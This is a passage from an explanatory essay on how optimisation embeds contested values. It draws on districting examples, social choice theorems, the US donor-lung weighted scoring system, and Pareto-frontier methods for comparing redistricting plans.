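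Russell Ackoff, who had set up an early doctoral programme in operations research with Churchman, came to think the field's whole approach was wrong. In *The Future of Operational Research Is Past* (1979), he criticised both its use of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity. He complained, in a passage reproduced in McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003), that people had come to identify operations research with models and algorithms instead of the ability to formulate problems, and that the available techniques now determined which situations the field dealt with. Weaver and Hess's districting method fits this complaint fairly well, because both its measure and its program were borrowed.

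Ackoff's other main objection was that managers face "complex systems of changing problems that interact with each other", which he called *messes*, rather than separate problems (quoted in *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems*). He therefore preferred a partial solution to a whole mess over complete solutions to each of its parts. The national contest for the House is a mess in this sense, because a state that gives up its gerrymander may leave another state's gerrymander with nothing to offset it.

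This objection would apply even if everyone shared the same aim. A firm whose managers all want profit can still make a mess worse by optimising one department. The objection is a reason to distrust narrow models in general, not to think contested objectives are special.

*Environmental Decision Making*, which discusses a proposed dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware River, deals more directly with disagreement. If groups weight the parts of their objective functions differently enough, the same analysis will recommend such different policies that rational principles alone cannot resolve the dispute. The essay refers readers to the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, who had questioned the neutrality of such analysis in *Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?* (1972). In *The Ideology of Efficiency*, Bromley (1990) argued that economic efficiency "has no claim to objectivity" as a standard for policy,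 but that an analyst can still study the choices objectively. For example, an analyst can report accurately that a plan has 29 cut edges without implying that the state ought to adopt it.

### How a model can misplace a value

A modeller can also distort an aim that everyone has agreed to include. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) followed optimisation from the choice of variables to the use of the answer and identified six problems that people tend to neglect.

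| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified values | The model omits a value or gives it the wrong role | A shirt company minimises the cost of textiles and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions |
| Faulty decision boundaries | The model separates decisions that affect each other | A transit authority decides on carpool lanes first and tolls afterwards |
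| Neglect of other people's aims | The objective reflects narrow interests | A company board with no union members puts dividends ahead of pay |
| Mislabelling and mismeasurement | The data record something other than what matters | A health algorithm predicts patients' costs instead of their needs, and recommends extra care for too few Black patients |
| Faulty solution steps | A shortcut changes the problem or gives a poor answer | An analyst calls an approximate answer optimal without saying how far off it could be |
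| "Optimal" as a justification | People treat the best score as a sufficient reason to act | An official calls a sentencing policy optimal without saying for what purpose |

Technical work can fix some of these problems. An analyst can publish the error bounds, and a transit authority can choose its tolls and lanes together. But better technique cannot settle how a board should divide a company's earnings between shareholders and workers. The health algorithm is a mixed case because better data would help measure need, but somebody first had to notice that cost was the wrong target.

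The error in the first row, giving a value the wrong role, often comes from choosing whether to treat that value as a constraint or an objective. Laufer and colleagues describe two ways a city could provide transport. Private companies could maximise profit under a contract that requires some service to low-income neighbourhoods, or a public agency could maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but they can lead to very different levels of service.

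Suppose the city's busy routes make $10 million a year, and each route to a low-income neighbourhood loses $1 million. If the contract requires four such routes, a company will run four and keep $6 million. An agency that only has to break even can run ten. The company has no reason to run a fifth, because a constraint rules out bad options but gives no one a reason to prefer one permitted option over another. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions therefore tend to "bump up against" the constraints.

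A districting law can have the same effect. In the earlier example of a state with 100 voters, competitive districts needed intricate boundaries. If the law requires the simplest shapes with at least one competitive district, the mapmaker will tend to draw exactly one. If it requires as many competitive districts as possible within a limit on intricacy, the mapmaker may draw up to four. Two legislators who agree that compactness and competition both matter could still find that they disagree mostly about which one to make the objective.

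Making a value the objective can also be a mistake. A car is safest when it stays parked, so even companies that like to say they build the safest cars have to build ones that are safe enough and also take buyers where they want to go.

Laufer and colleagues write that where objectives are "contested, numerous, complex or conflicting", people sometimes conclude that they should refuse to optimise at all. They do not say when refusal is right, and elsewhere they call optimisation a powerful tool. A consultant who thinks a client's objective is indefensible can refuse, but this is harder for the state, which needs a set of electoral districts before the next election.

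### What a state reveals by choosing a map

A state that adopts a map by bargaining instead of optimising still chooses one map over others. An economist might object that this choice reveals an unstated ranking of the competing aims. The objection has some force, because when the Supreme Court declined in *Rucho* to choose a standard of fairness, North Carolina's and Maryland's legislatures kept the power to apply their own.

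But a choice usually reveals much less than a full objective function. Suppose the same state adopts plan P (proportional seats, no competitive districts) and rejects plan C (four competitive districts, but two seats too many for party A). Let a be the penalty for each seat out of proportion and b the reward for each competitive district, and score each plan by its penalties minus its rewards, so that lower is better. Plan P scores 0 and plan C scores 2a − 4b. If legislators compared the plans this way, their choice of P reveals that 2a is greater than 4b, so a misallocated seat matters more than twice as much to them as a competitive district, but it does not reveal how much more.

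The legislators may not have compared the plans this way. Party A's incumbents may have wanted three safe seats and party B's two, with nobody caring about proportionality. The vote is consistent with either account. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be made to look like the solution to an optimisation problem by limiting the options and framing the objective in the right way. An objective reconstructed after the vote may therefore have little to do with why the legislators voted as they did.

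The objection shows that a state cannot avoid trade-offs by refusing to optimise, and that the losers are entitled to ask what the winners put first. But it does not show that the state must agree on a formula before it chooses, since people often decide between two plans without being able to state weights that would rank every other plan.

### Planning as argument

Rittel and Webber proposed treating planning as "an argumentative process" rather than as setting up a model and then solving it. Participants would criticise each other's judgements while working out both what the problem is and what to do about it. In districting, people might begin by objecting to a draft map and discover from their objections what they want districts to do. A resident who had never thought about compactness might learn that it matters less to them than keeping their town whole.

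Rittel and Webber did not explain how such an argument should end when people still disagree, and they admitted that they had no theory for resolving the questions of equity that divide a diverse society. People can understand a dispute better after arguing about it and still be unwilling to compromise. A party with a majority may see no reason to listen, and a state with a filing deadline needs some rule for closing the discussion.

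Some operations researchers tried to give the discussion more structure. *Taming Hard Problems with Soft O.R.* (2009), from INFORMS, the American professional society for the field, describes rigorous but non-mathematical methods for wicked problems and messes, including *cognitive mapping* and the *Strategic Choice Approach*. These methods are called "soft OR" to distinguish them from the field's traditional mathematical modelling.

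Mathematical models can still help people argue about aims, even though they cannot supply the aim. Tomlinson agreed with Ackoff that the mess, not the model, should be at the centre of the work. But in his experience the conversation a model provokes is often more valuable than its recommendations. A manager answers the analyst's questions, sees the model produce an unacceptable result, and realises the answers had left something out. By the time the model is finished, the manager may understand the situation well enough to do without it. Tomlinson was describing managers in organisations, who have more reason to cooperate than rival parties do. Still, a legislator who rejects the top-scoring map has to say what is wrong with it, and may reveal an aim that was missing from the formula.

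Rowen, in *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid*, similarly includes exploring and comparing the ends of policy among the analyst's tasks. One way to compare ends is to find out what each would require. Wildavsky (1967), in *PPBS*, an essay on government budgeting, noted that whether an objective is worth pursuing may depend on the cost of achieving it. An analyst who learns the cost may therefore have to change the objective. Without a solver, Iowans debating whether near-perfect population equality is worth more cut edges would not know that it requires six more than a 5% limit does.

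## The case for combining the competing aims into one score

Two Iowans who know that near-perfect population equality requires six more cut edges can still disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile. Becker and Solomon see this as an obstacle, because optimisation tools "require everyone to agree on a single scoring function". Decision analysts, who help people make difficult choices systematically, are more hopeful and treat the disagreement as information. An analyst can ask each person how much of one aim they would give up for another, combine the answers into one score, and have a computer search for the plan that scores best. People then have to agree only on how to combine their views.

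### Adding up the aims

The simplest combined score is a *weighted sum*. The analyst rates each plan from 0 to 1 on every criterion, multiplies each rating by that criterion's weight, and adds the results. If the weights for proportionality, competition and compactness are p, k and c, which add up to 1, then:

score = p × proportionality + k × competition + c × compactness

Among the three plans for the state with 100 voters, P rates 1 for proportionality because its seats match the votes exactly, while U and C rate 0 because party A wins every seat. Plan C rates 0.8 for competition because four of its five districts are competitive. For compactness, we can assume ratings of 1 for U, 0.6 for P and 0.4 for C.

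| Plan | Ratings (proportionality, competition, compactness) | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| P | 1, 0, 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| C | 0, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Plan P scores highest with equal weights, U with a heavy weight on compactness, and C with a heavy weight on competition. Plan U wins only narrowly. If the other two aims have equal weights, U beats P only when compactness has more than five-ninths of the total weight.

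The weights set how much of one aim makes up for a loss in another, so an analyst can find them by asking about particular swaps. Suppose a legislator is indifferent between plan U and an imaginary plan that rates 0.5 for proportionality, 0 for competition and 0.6 for compactness. Gaining 0.5 of proportionality then makes up for losing 0.4 of compactness, so the weights on proportionality and compactness, p and c, must be in the ratio 4 to 5. The analyst can find the remaining weight by asking a similar question about competition.

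Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard work on *multi-attribute utility theory*, explains when adding ratings is legitimate. With three or more criteria, the main condition is *mutual preferential independence*. If plans share the same ratings on any of the criteria, a person's ranking of those plans must not depend on what the shared ratings are. If this condition holds, along with technical conditions such as continuity, there is some set of rating scales and weights for which the weighted sum ranks plans as the person does.

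Reasonable people can fail this condition. A voter might give up a lot of compactness for proportional seats when every district is safe, because the map then more or less decides the result. If most districts are competitive, the expected seat count is a less reliable guide to the result, and the same voter might give up very little. No single pair of weights for proportionality and compactness can represent both preferences.

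Adding ratings requires a stronger condition when results are uncertain, as they are for any plan whose effects depend on future votes. In one gamble, a coin toss decides between a plan that rates 1 on both proportionality and competition and a plan that rates 0 on both. In a second gamble, the toss decides which criterion gets the 1 and which gets the 0. Each criterion has an even chance of a 1 in both gambles, so a sum with equal weights gives them the same expected score. A cautious voter may much prefer the second gamble, which cannot fail on both criteria. The stronger condition, *additive independence*, rules out that preference because it requires people to care only about the chances on each criterion separately. Keeney and Raiffa show that a weaker condition permits a score that multiplies ratings as well as adding them. This score can represent the voter's caution, but the analyst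 has to elicit one more constant.

### From one person's weights to everyone's

The state's voters might fall into three equal groups. The first gives the three aims weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and ranks the plans U, P, C. The second weights the aims equally and ranks the plans P, C, U. The third uses weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, which give scores of 0.60 for C, 0.30 for U and 0.28 for P, so it ranks the plans C, U, P.

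The majority's preferences are inconsistent, even though each group's are consistent. Two groups out of three prefer U to P, two prefer P to C, and two prefer C to U. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. If the state votes on U against P and then puts the winner up against C, C wins. If it starts with P against C, U wins, and if it starts with C against U, P wins.

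Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951, revised 1963) that no other way of combining rankings avoids every such difficulty. Suppose a finite group of at least two people rank at least three options, possibly with ties. Arrow wanted a rule that turns their rankings into a collective ranking, which must compare every pair of options and be transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). He set four conditions:

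- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preference between any two options always becomes the collective preference, whatever the others want.

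No rule can meet all four conditions, so anyone who designs a rule has to give up at least one of them. Majority voting satisfies the last three, but with some combinations of rankings it produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The theorem does not imply that cycles are common or that collective decisions are meaningless.

### The price of escaping Arrow's theorem

One way out is to give up unrestricted domain. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people cannot cycle if the options lie on a line, and each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options on such a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. In the example every plan is some group's last choice, so the plans cannot be arranged on such a line. Iowans who disagree only about how to trade cut edges against population equality might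 fit Black's condition, because they could order the plans from most compact to most equal. People who disagree about three or more aims usually won't fit it, and the state cannot require them to.

Another way to avoid the cycle is to use more information than rankings contain. If the state averages the three groups' scores, C gets 0.467, P gets 0.458 and U gets 0.411. But the result now depends on numbers that nobody can check. For example, the group that favours P could report weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead of equal ones. Its ranking would still be P, C, U, but P's average would rise to 0.52 and C's would fall to 0.41.

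Averaging also assumes that one unit on one group's scale matters as much as one unit on another's. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when we measure the strength of each person's preferences, unless the measurements are comparable between people.

In 1955, John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding competing aims into one score. Suppose every individual and society as a whole rank gambles according to expected utility theory, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Harsanyi proved that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. If society also prefers a gamble whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, all the weights are positive.

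This result is strong given how mild its assumptions look, but it does not set the weights, so someone still has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which rival parties may not. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society should not always follow expected utility theory. If two patients have equal claims to one organ, the sum of utilities is the same whether a doctor picks one of them or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer.

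### A weighted sum for donor lungs

The United States has used a weighted sum to allocate scarce donor lungs since 9 March 2023. According to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, 3,710 candidates joined the waiting list in 2024, but there were only 3,340 transplants from deceased donors.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, used to sort lung candidates into 36 classes by features such as age, distance and blood type, and rank them only within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how a lung could go to a patient 249 nautical miles from the donor ahead of a much more urgent patient 251 nautical miles away. Under the new system, each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on each of nine attributes, and the weighted ratings add up to a score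 out of 100. A candidate who rates 75.608 for urgency, which has a weight of 25%, gets 18.902 points for it.

The rating scales involve value judgements too. Each extra day a patient can expect to live after a transplant earns the same number of points, but points for urgency rise faster as death approaches. Under the formula in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), someone expected to live for half of the coming year without a transplant got about 4 of the 25 points, whereas a straight line would have given 12.5. The network's lung committee defended the curve as fair. A day's delay takes 1% of the remaining time from someone who can wait 100 days, but 25% from someone who can wait four.

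To set the weights, the committee first looked at those the old policy implied. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, fitted a points system to past matches and found that closeness to the donor carried 81% of the weight. That figure depends on a comparison with a candidate 4,415 nautical miles away, and would be far lower over realistic distances.

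The network also asked people what the weights should be. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 196 participants compared six attributes in pairs, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (one is extremely important compared with the other). The *analytic hierarchy process* turns these comparisons into weights. If someone considers urgency twice as important as survival, survival twice as important as travel, and urgency four times as important as travel, the weights are about 57% for urgency, 29% for survival and 14% for travel.

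The participants took eight minutes on average. About 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. OPTN (2020) noted that many of the patients lived around Washington, DC, where a committee member had encouraged them to take part. The groups disagreed substantially. When dividing weight between urgency and survival after a transplant, the general public gave survival 64%, hospital staff gave it 44%, and the committee's own members gave it about 25%. People who worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors, ranked having once donated an organ first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

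Alcorn compared the old policy with averages that counted each of the six groups equally. Laboratory specialists made up 4% of the participants, so each of them counted about eleven times as much as each member of hospital staff. Counting every participant equally would have let the hospital staff dominate. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which weighting is right, and the choice matters whenever the groups want different things.

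| Aim | Implied by old policy (%) | Participants' average, 2020 (%) | From March 2023 (%) | From May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Hard-to-match biology | 5 (blood type only) | 18 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Age under 18 | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past organ donation | none | 11 | 5 | 4.72 |
| Efficient placement | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

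The committee started with the averages and adjusted them after simulating different weights. With equal weights on urgency and survival, an efficiency weight of 20% led to 280 deaths on the waiting list and a median distance of 236 nautical miles between donor and recipient. A weight of 10% led to 260 deaths and 353 miles. The old policy led to 435 deaths and 195 miles. The committee chose 10%, in effect accepting 117 more miles for 20 fewer deaths. Doubling the weight on urgency relative to survival would have reduced the deaths to 231, but equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The committee gave past donors only 5% because very few of them ever need a lung and a higher weight would have taken points from something else.

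### Results and revisions

OPTN (2024) compared the score's first year with the year before. Transplants rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years on the waiting list, and deaths or removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17. These are large improvements, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the score's effect from that of other changes. The simulations had predicted fewer deaths but a lower transplant rate, because patients who could safely wait would wait longer. Something the simulations left out must have helped to raise the rate. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found no change in survival six months after transplant, but the score uses predicted survival over five years, and the first patients to receive lungs under it will not reach five years until 2028.

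Patients with type O blood did worse at first. They can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to everyone else. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* recorded that their transplants fell from 308 to 276 in the early months. In July 2023 the network discovered that the simulations behind the policy had not screened out incompatible blood types. It changed the blood-type points that September, and transplant rates for type O patients rose. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) complained that people had only 14 days to comment on the revision. Even a careful consultation about how much blood type should matter could not have caught this error, because it was in the simulations' predictions.

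The next dispute was about values as well as predictions. In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network reported that lungs had gone to patients out of the official order more often since the score was introduced. On 20 November the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the efficiency weight from 10% to 15% and reduce every other weight in proportion. The board hoped that shorter distances, and fewer hospitals near the top of each list, would make the order easier to follow. The change took effect in May 2026.

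The board also replaced the distance scales, which probably matters more than the new weight. Under the old formulas, a candidate at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor had about 2.8 fewer points than an otherwise identical candidate next door. Under the new formula, the gap is 11.25 points, about four times as large, although the weight rose by only half. This gap is larger than the maximum a patient can now earn for blood type and antibodies combined (9.44 points).

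The lung committee had voted unanimously to leave the efficiency weight alone while it studied the problem. ISHLT (2026) argued that out-of-order allocation had returned to its earlier level by the time the board voted, and that the network had not finished the modelling the committee requested. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Donna Appell described patients with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare disease that can destroy the lungs. The disease also causes bleeding, and the transfusions used to treat it can leave patients with antibodies that make a compatible donor hard to find. The lower weight on biology and the higher weight on distance both put these patients at a disadvantage. The emergency change will expire after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently.

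### Values without a common measure

Some philosophers think that adding up aims is a mistake even when the predictions are right and the consultation is fair. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a legislator cannot say whether plan P or plan C is better, and someone then improves P slightly by smoothing one of its boundaries. If P and C had been equally good, the improved P would be better than C. But the legislator may still be unable to say which is better, which suggests that the plans were never equal. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it gives either one plan a higher score or both the same score, and any improvement would break the tie.

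More thought could help if the legislator is unsure of the right weights, but Elizabeth Anderson's objection in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) applies even if the legislator is sure of them. She argues that people properly value different things in different ways, such as respecting persons but using tools, and that a single scale loses these distinctions. Hinds County's Black residents had a claim not to have their community split up. A planner who gave that claim 5% of a score, and let a large enough improvement in road mileage outweigh it, would have misunderstood it. This is a good reason to treat some claims as constraints, but it doesn't settle how to choose among plans that respect them.

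Ruth Chang takes a more moderate position in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Chang argues that options that share no unit of measurement can still be comparable, and that they may be "on a par", which is different from being equal. In later work Chang adds that people can commit to one such option. On this view a state could adopt a weight as a commitment, without claiming to have measured how much compactness is worth.

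The usual reply to all three is that scarcity forces trade-offs anyway. Only one candidate can receive a particular lung, and the classes used before 2023 gave distance a very large weight that nobody had deliberately chosen. But people can choose without a fixed exchange rate between aims, as legislators do when they bargain over a map. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes the ethicist Robert Veatch's proposal to rank principles such as equal treatment above the aim of producing the most benefit. A strict ranking needs no exchange rate, but it shares a defect with the old 250-mile boundary, because the smallest difference on the higher principle outweighs any difference on the lower one.

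The reply is more persuasive for allocating lungs than for drawing districts. The network has to rank candidates thousands of times a year, quickly and consistently, so it needs a rule that covers cases nobody has discussed. It still leaves some room for judgement, since doctors can ask a review board to adjust a patient's points. A legislature usually draws one congressional plan a decade and has time to compare the serious contenders directly.

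### When a weight binds someone who rejects it

Patients need one list, and any list involves trade-offs. A patient who rejects the weights would still be worse off if each hospital used its own, so even dissenters have a reason to accept some common weight. This is a stronger argument for the weights than the fact that they are an average of people's opinions. An average may match nobody's opinion, and someone who thinks past donors deserve 12% has not agreed to 5% by filling in a questionnaire. Whether dissenters should accept this particular weight depends on how the network chose it.

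The 2023 weights have a fairly good claim to be accepted. The committee consulted for two years, published its simulations, and explained why it departed from what participants wanted. Someone who lost the argument about past donors could see the reason and challenge it later. The 2026 weights have a weaker claim, even if 15% turns out to be the better number, because the board overrode its specialists and invited public comment only afterwards. In its comment, LifeLink of Florida, an organ procurement organisation, accepted that the board had the authority to decide, but said that the board should explain why it rejected the committee's recommendation.

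Districting weights are harder than lung allocation weights to justify to the people who lose by them. Most people who might one day need a lung do not know whether they will be type O or live far from a donor hospital's usual partners, or at least have no party organised around those differences. Political parties know roughly which weights would help them, and a legislative majority can impose those weights on the minority. The minority also has less assurance that it can revise the weights later, because districting weights for a state legislature help determine who will vote on the next set. Lung weights do not affect who sits on the lung committee.

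## The case for computing a set of options and leaving the choice to people

A party that expects to lose seats under a set of weights has little reason to accept them, but it may accept using a computer only to rule out inferior plans. If one plan is better than another on some aims and no worse on the rest, everyone who shares those aims can reject the second plan, however they weight them. A computer can search for such improvements, discard the inferior plans, and pass the rest to a legislature, commission or court, so that a body that answers to the public makes the choice.

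### Dominated plans and the Pareto frontier

Suppose someone finds a fourth plan, plan D, for the state with 100 voters. It puts 11, 11, 9, 9 and 20 of party A's supporters in the five districts. Party A wins three seats and party B two, in proportion to their votes, and four of the districts are competitive.

| Plan | Seats, A–B | Proportionality | Competition | Compactness | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
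| U | 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| P | 3–2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | none |
| C | 5–0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | D |
| D | 3–2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | none |

Plan D *dominates* plan C because it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. In symbols, if f_j(x) is the rating of plan x on criterion j, then x dominates y when f_j(x) ≥ f_j(y) for every j and f_j(x) > f_j(y) for at least one j. The plans that no other plan dominates, here U, P and D, make up the *Pareto frontier*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

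Finding plan D eliminates plan C and also settles the majority vote. The three groups of voters described earlier had rankings of U, P and C that produced a cycle. With D available and their weights unchanged, two of the groups put D first, and the third is indifferent between D and U. Plan D therefore beats each of the other plans in a majority vote, so the cycle no longer matters.

Other people could still disagree. Someone who weights proportionality, competition and compactness at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 would choose P, which scores 0.70 to D's 0.68. Someone who weights compactness at 0.8 would choose U. But the dispute is narrower, because supporters of P and D agree on proportional seats and only have to argue about whether four competitive districts are worth a drop in compactness from 0.6 to 0.4.

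If all the weights are positive, the plan with the highest weighted sum is always on the frontier, but some plans on the frontier don't have the highest sum under any weights. Suppose three plans are scored on two criteria, and their scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. If the weights sum to 1, the third plan always scores 0.4 and one of the first two scores at least 0.5. Maximising a weighted sum therefore never selects the third plan, a compromise that a legislature could choose if it saw the whole frontier.

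### Choosing when there is no best option

A computer that returns three plans may have finished its job, and Amartya Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) helps explain why. Sen calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better than it. When a person can rank every pair of options, the optimal options and the maximal options are the same. When some pairs have no ranking, there may be no optimal option, but any finite set still has a maximal one, as long as the person's strict preferences do not run in a circle.

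Sen's example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better. Either haystack would have been a maximal choice, and starving was worse than both. A state that cannot rank P and D is in a similar position when it needs a map for the next election. Sen also distinguishes rankings that are incomplete for now, because people need more time or information, from those they expect to stay incomplete. A legislator who agrees with Raz that some values are incommensurable has the second kind. A legislator with either kind of ranking can choose from the frontier.

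Choosing maximal options can go wrong if they are compared two at a time. Suppose the state has plan D and considers replacing it with U. Neither dominates the other, so the state may switch. Ten years later it compares U with C, and because neither dominates, it may switch again. After two permissible steps, the state has plan C, even though its original plan, D, dominates C. It could have avoided this by keeping D in the comparison, which is a good reason to compute the whole set of contenders before anyone votes.

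Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes another way to choose without a maximum, in which people set an acceptable level for each aim and take the first option that reaches all of them. They raise the levels if acceptable options are easy to find and lower them if they find none. Simon later called this *satisficing*. It suits a contested objective because people who would never agree on weights may agree on minimums. If legislators insist on proportional seats and at least two competitive districts, only D qualifies among the four plans.

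Satisficing, unlike choosing from the frontier, can select a dominated plan. If the legislators ask only for four competitive districts and a compactness rating of 0.4, both C and D qualify, and the state will adopt C, a dominated plan, if somebody proposes it first. A party that has already studied the plans can also argue for minimums that only its favourite meets. Discarding the dominated plans before applying the minimums solves the first problem but not the second.

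### Searching for the frontier in Wisconsin

No computer can list every lawful plan for a state and cross out the dominated ones, so researchers approximate the frontier. Swamy, King and Jacobson (2022), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Politically Fair Districting*, did this for Wisconsin's eight congressional districts. They measured compactness by moment of inertia, as Weaver and Hess had, but counted distance in steps between neighbouring areas. They also used three measures of political fairness:

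- The *efficiency gap* is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, as a share of all votes. A vote is wasted if it goes to a loser, or to a winner who already has enough.
- *Partisan asymmetry* measures how differently the parties would do with the same share of the vote. It compares the seats each party would win as its support rises or falls equally in every district.
- *Competitiveness* is the largest winning margin in any district, so a lower number is better.

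They paired compactness with each fairness measure in turn and applied the *ε-constraint method* to each pair. The computer finds the most compact plan with no limit on, say, the efficiency gap. It then requires a slightly smaller gap than that plan has, and finds the most compact plan that complies. It keeps tightening the limit until it can find no more plans, then removes any plan that another one dominates.

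Wisconsin has 1,409 census tracts, too many for an exact search, so Swamy and colleagues merged neighbouring tracts in three rounds, leaving either 177 or 224 larger units depending on the merging rule. They solved the smaller problem, then returned to the original tracts and made small changes to improve compactness. District populations could differ from the ideal by up to 2%. They used the average of the 2012 and 2016 presidential votes, which gave Democrats 51.6%.

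The three searches produced these plans at the fairest end of each frontier:

| Aim paired with compactness | Efficiency gap | Partisan asymmetry | Largest margin | Seats, Democrats–Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small efficiency gap | 0.0188 | 0.0218 | 27.19% | 4–4 |
| Small partisan asymmetry | 0.0216 | 0.0002 | 14.39% | 4–4 |
| Competitive districts | 0.2202 | 0.0374 | 9.78% | 6–2 |

The competitive plan resembles plan C. No district has a margin of ten points or more, but Democrats win three-quarters of the seats with barely more than half the votes. The other two plans both split the seats evenly, and the symmetric plan looks better. Its efficiency gap is larger by less than 0.003, while its asymmetry is about a hundredth of the other plan's and its largest margin is about half. Leaving compactness aside, few people who saw both would pick the plan with the smaller efficiency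 gap.

The first search could not have revealed this, because it ignored asymmetry and competition. Similarly, a search that considered only compactness and competition would treat plans C and D as equally good, because they have equal ratings for both. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that optimising one pair of aims can produce poor results on the others, and recommend extending the method to more than two aims at once.

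The numbers are also approximate. The searches for competitive plans found 17 plans with one merging rule and 72 with the other, so the number of options depended heavily on a computational shortcut. The searches for symmetric plans ran out of time at every step. More seriously, the researchers added up votes by county and then divided them among each county's tracts by population, which gives a city and its suburbs the same party split if they are in the same county. The study shows that the method works on a problem of realistic size, but its figures are a poor guide to the choices Wisconsin had.

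Buchanan (2023), in *Political Districting*, describes later work on Arizona by members of the group, who considered more aims: compactness, partisan fairness, competitiveness and the number of districts where minorities form a majority. In Missouri, the League of Women Voters asked the group what the state's new criteria for legislative districts would mean for mapmaking. Dobbs, Swamy and colleagues, in *An Optimization Case Study in Analyzing Missouri Redistricting*, examined how those criteria interact with where voters live and with political fairness. In that study, the analysts explained the possibilities to a civic group, which is close to the role this view gives them.

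A frontier can also show that a dispute matters less than people thought. McCartan (2023), in *Finding Pareto Efficient Redistricting Plans with Short Bursts*, searched for Iowa plans whose districts are compact and equal in population. The program keeps a list of undominated plans, picks one at random and makes ten random changes in a row. It then adds the resulting plans to the list, deletes any that are now dominated, and repeats. After 10,000 rounds the list had 11 plans. Over most of the range, the state could improve one aim without making the other much worse, and the two conflicted seriously only at the extremes. Iowans who weighted the aims quite differently would therefore end up with similar plans.

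### Missing aims and different measures

Whether a plan is dominated depends on which aims are listed. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that models of public problems always leave out something important, so the best plan may be one that is inferior in the model. Modellers had recently begun to use several objectives instead of one, but Brill thought many still hoped to find "the answer".

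Plan D has a defect that none of the three ratings measures. If two A supporters in one of its 11-to-9 districts switch to B, party A has 58 of the 100 votes but only two of the five seats. Under plan C, A keeps most of the seats unless at least six supporters switch, two in each of three districts. A legislator who cares most that the majority party wins most of the seats could sensibly prefer C, which the computer has discarded. Adding majority rule to the criteria would bring C back, but people often recognise an aim only when they see a plan that violates it.

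Brill's remedy was to have models generate varied alternatives for people to evaluate and improve. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, observed that many solutions can have nearly the same scores yet be drastically different, so some may be much better on issues the model omits. Their "hop, skip and jump" method starts with a good solution, then looks for another that shares as little as possible with it while keeping every score above a chosen level. In districting, the computer might search for a plan that reuses as few of the first plan's boundaries as possible while staying within 5% of its scores. The new plan may be dominated, but only slightly, and it might keep whole a town that the first plan split.

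Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990), in *MGA*, reported experimental evidence that people working with a computer make better decisions when they see a few different alternatives than when they see a set of similar ones. This supports the method for a decision maker who wants to understand a problem. It is weaker evidence about rival parties, who may search varied options mainly for the plan that gives them the most seats.

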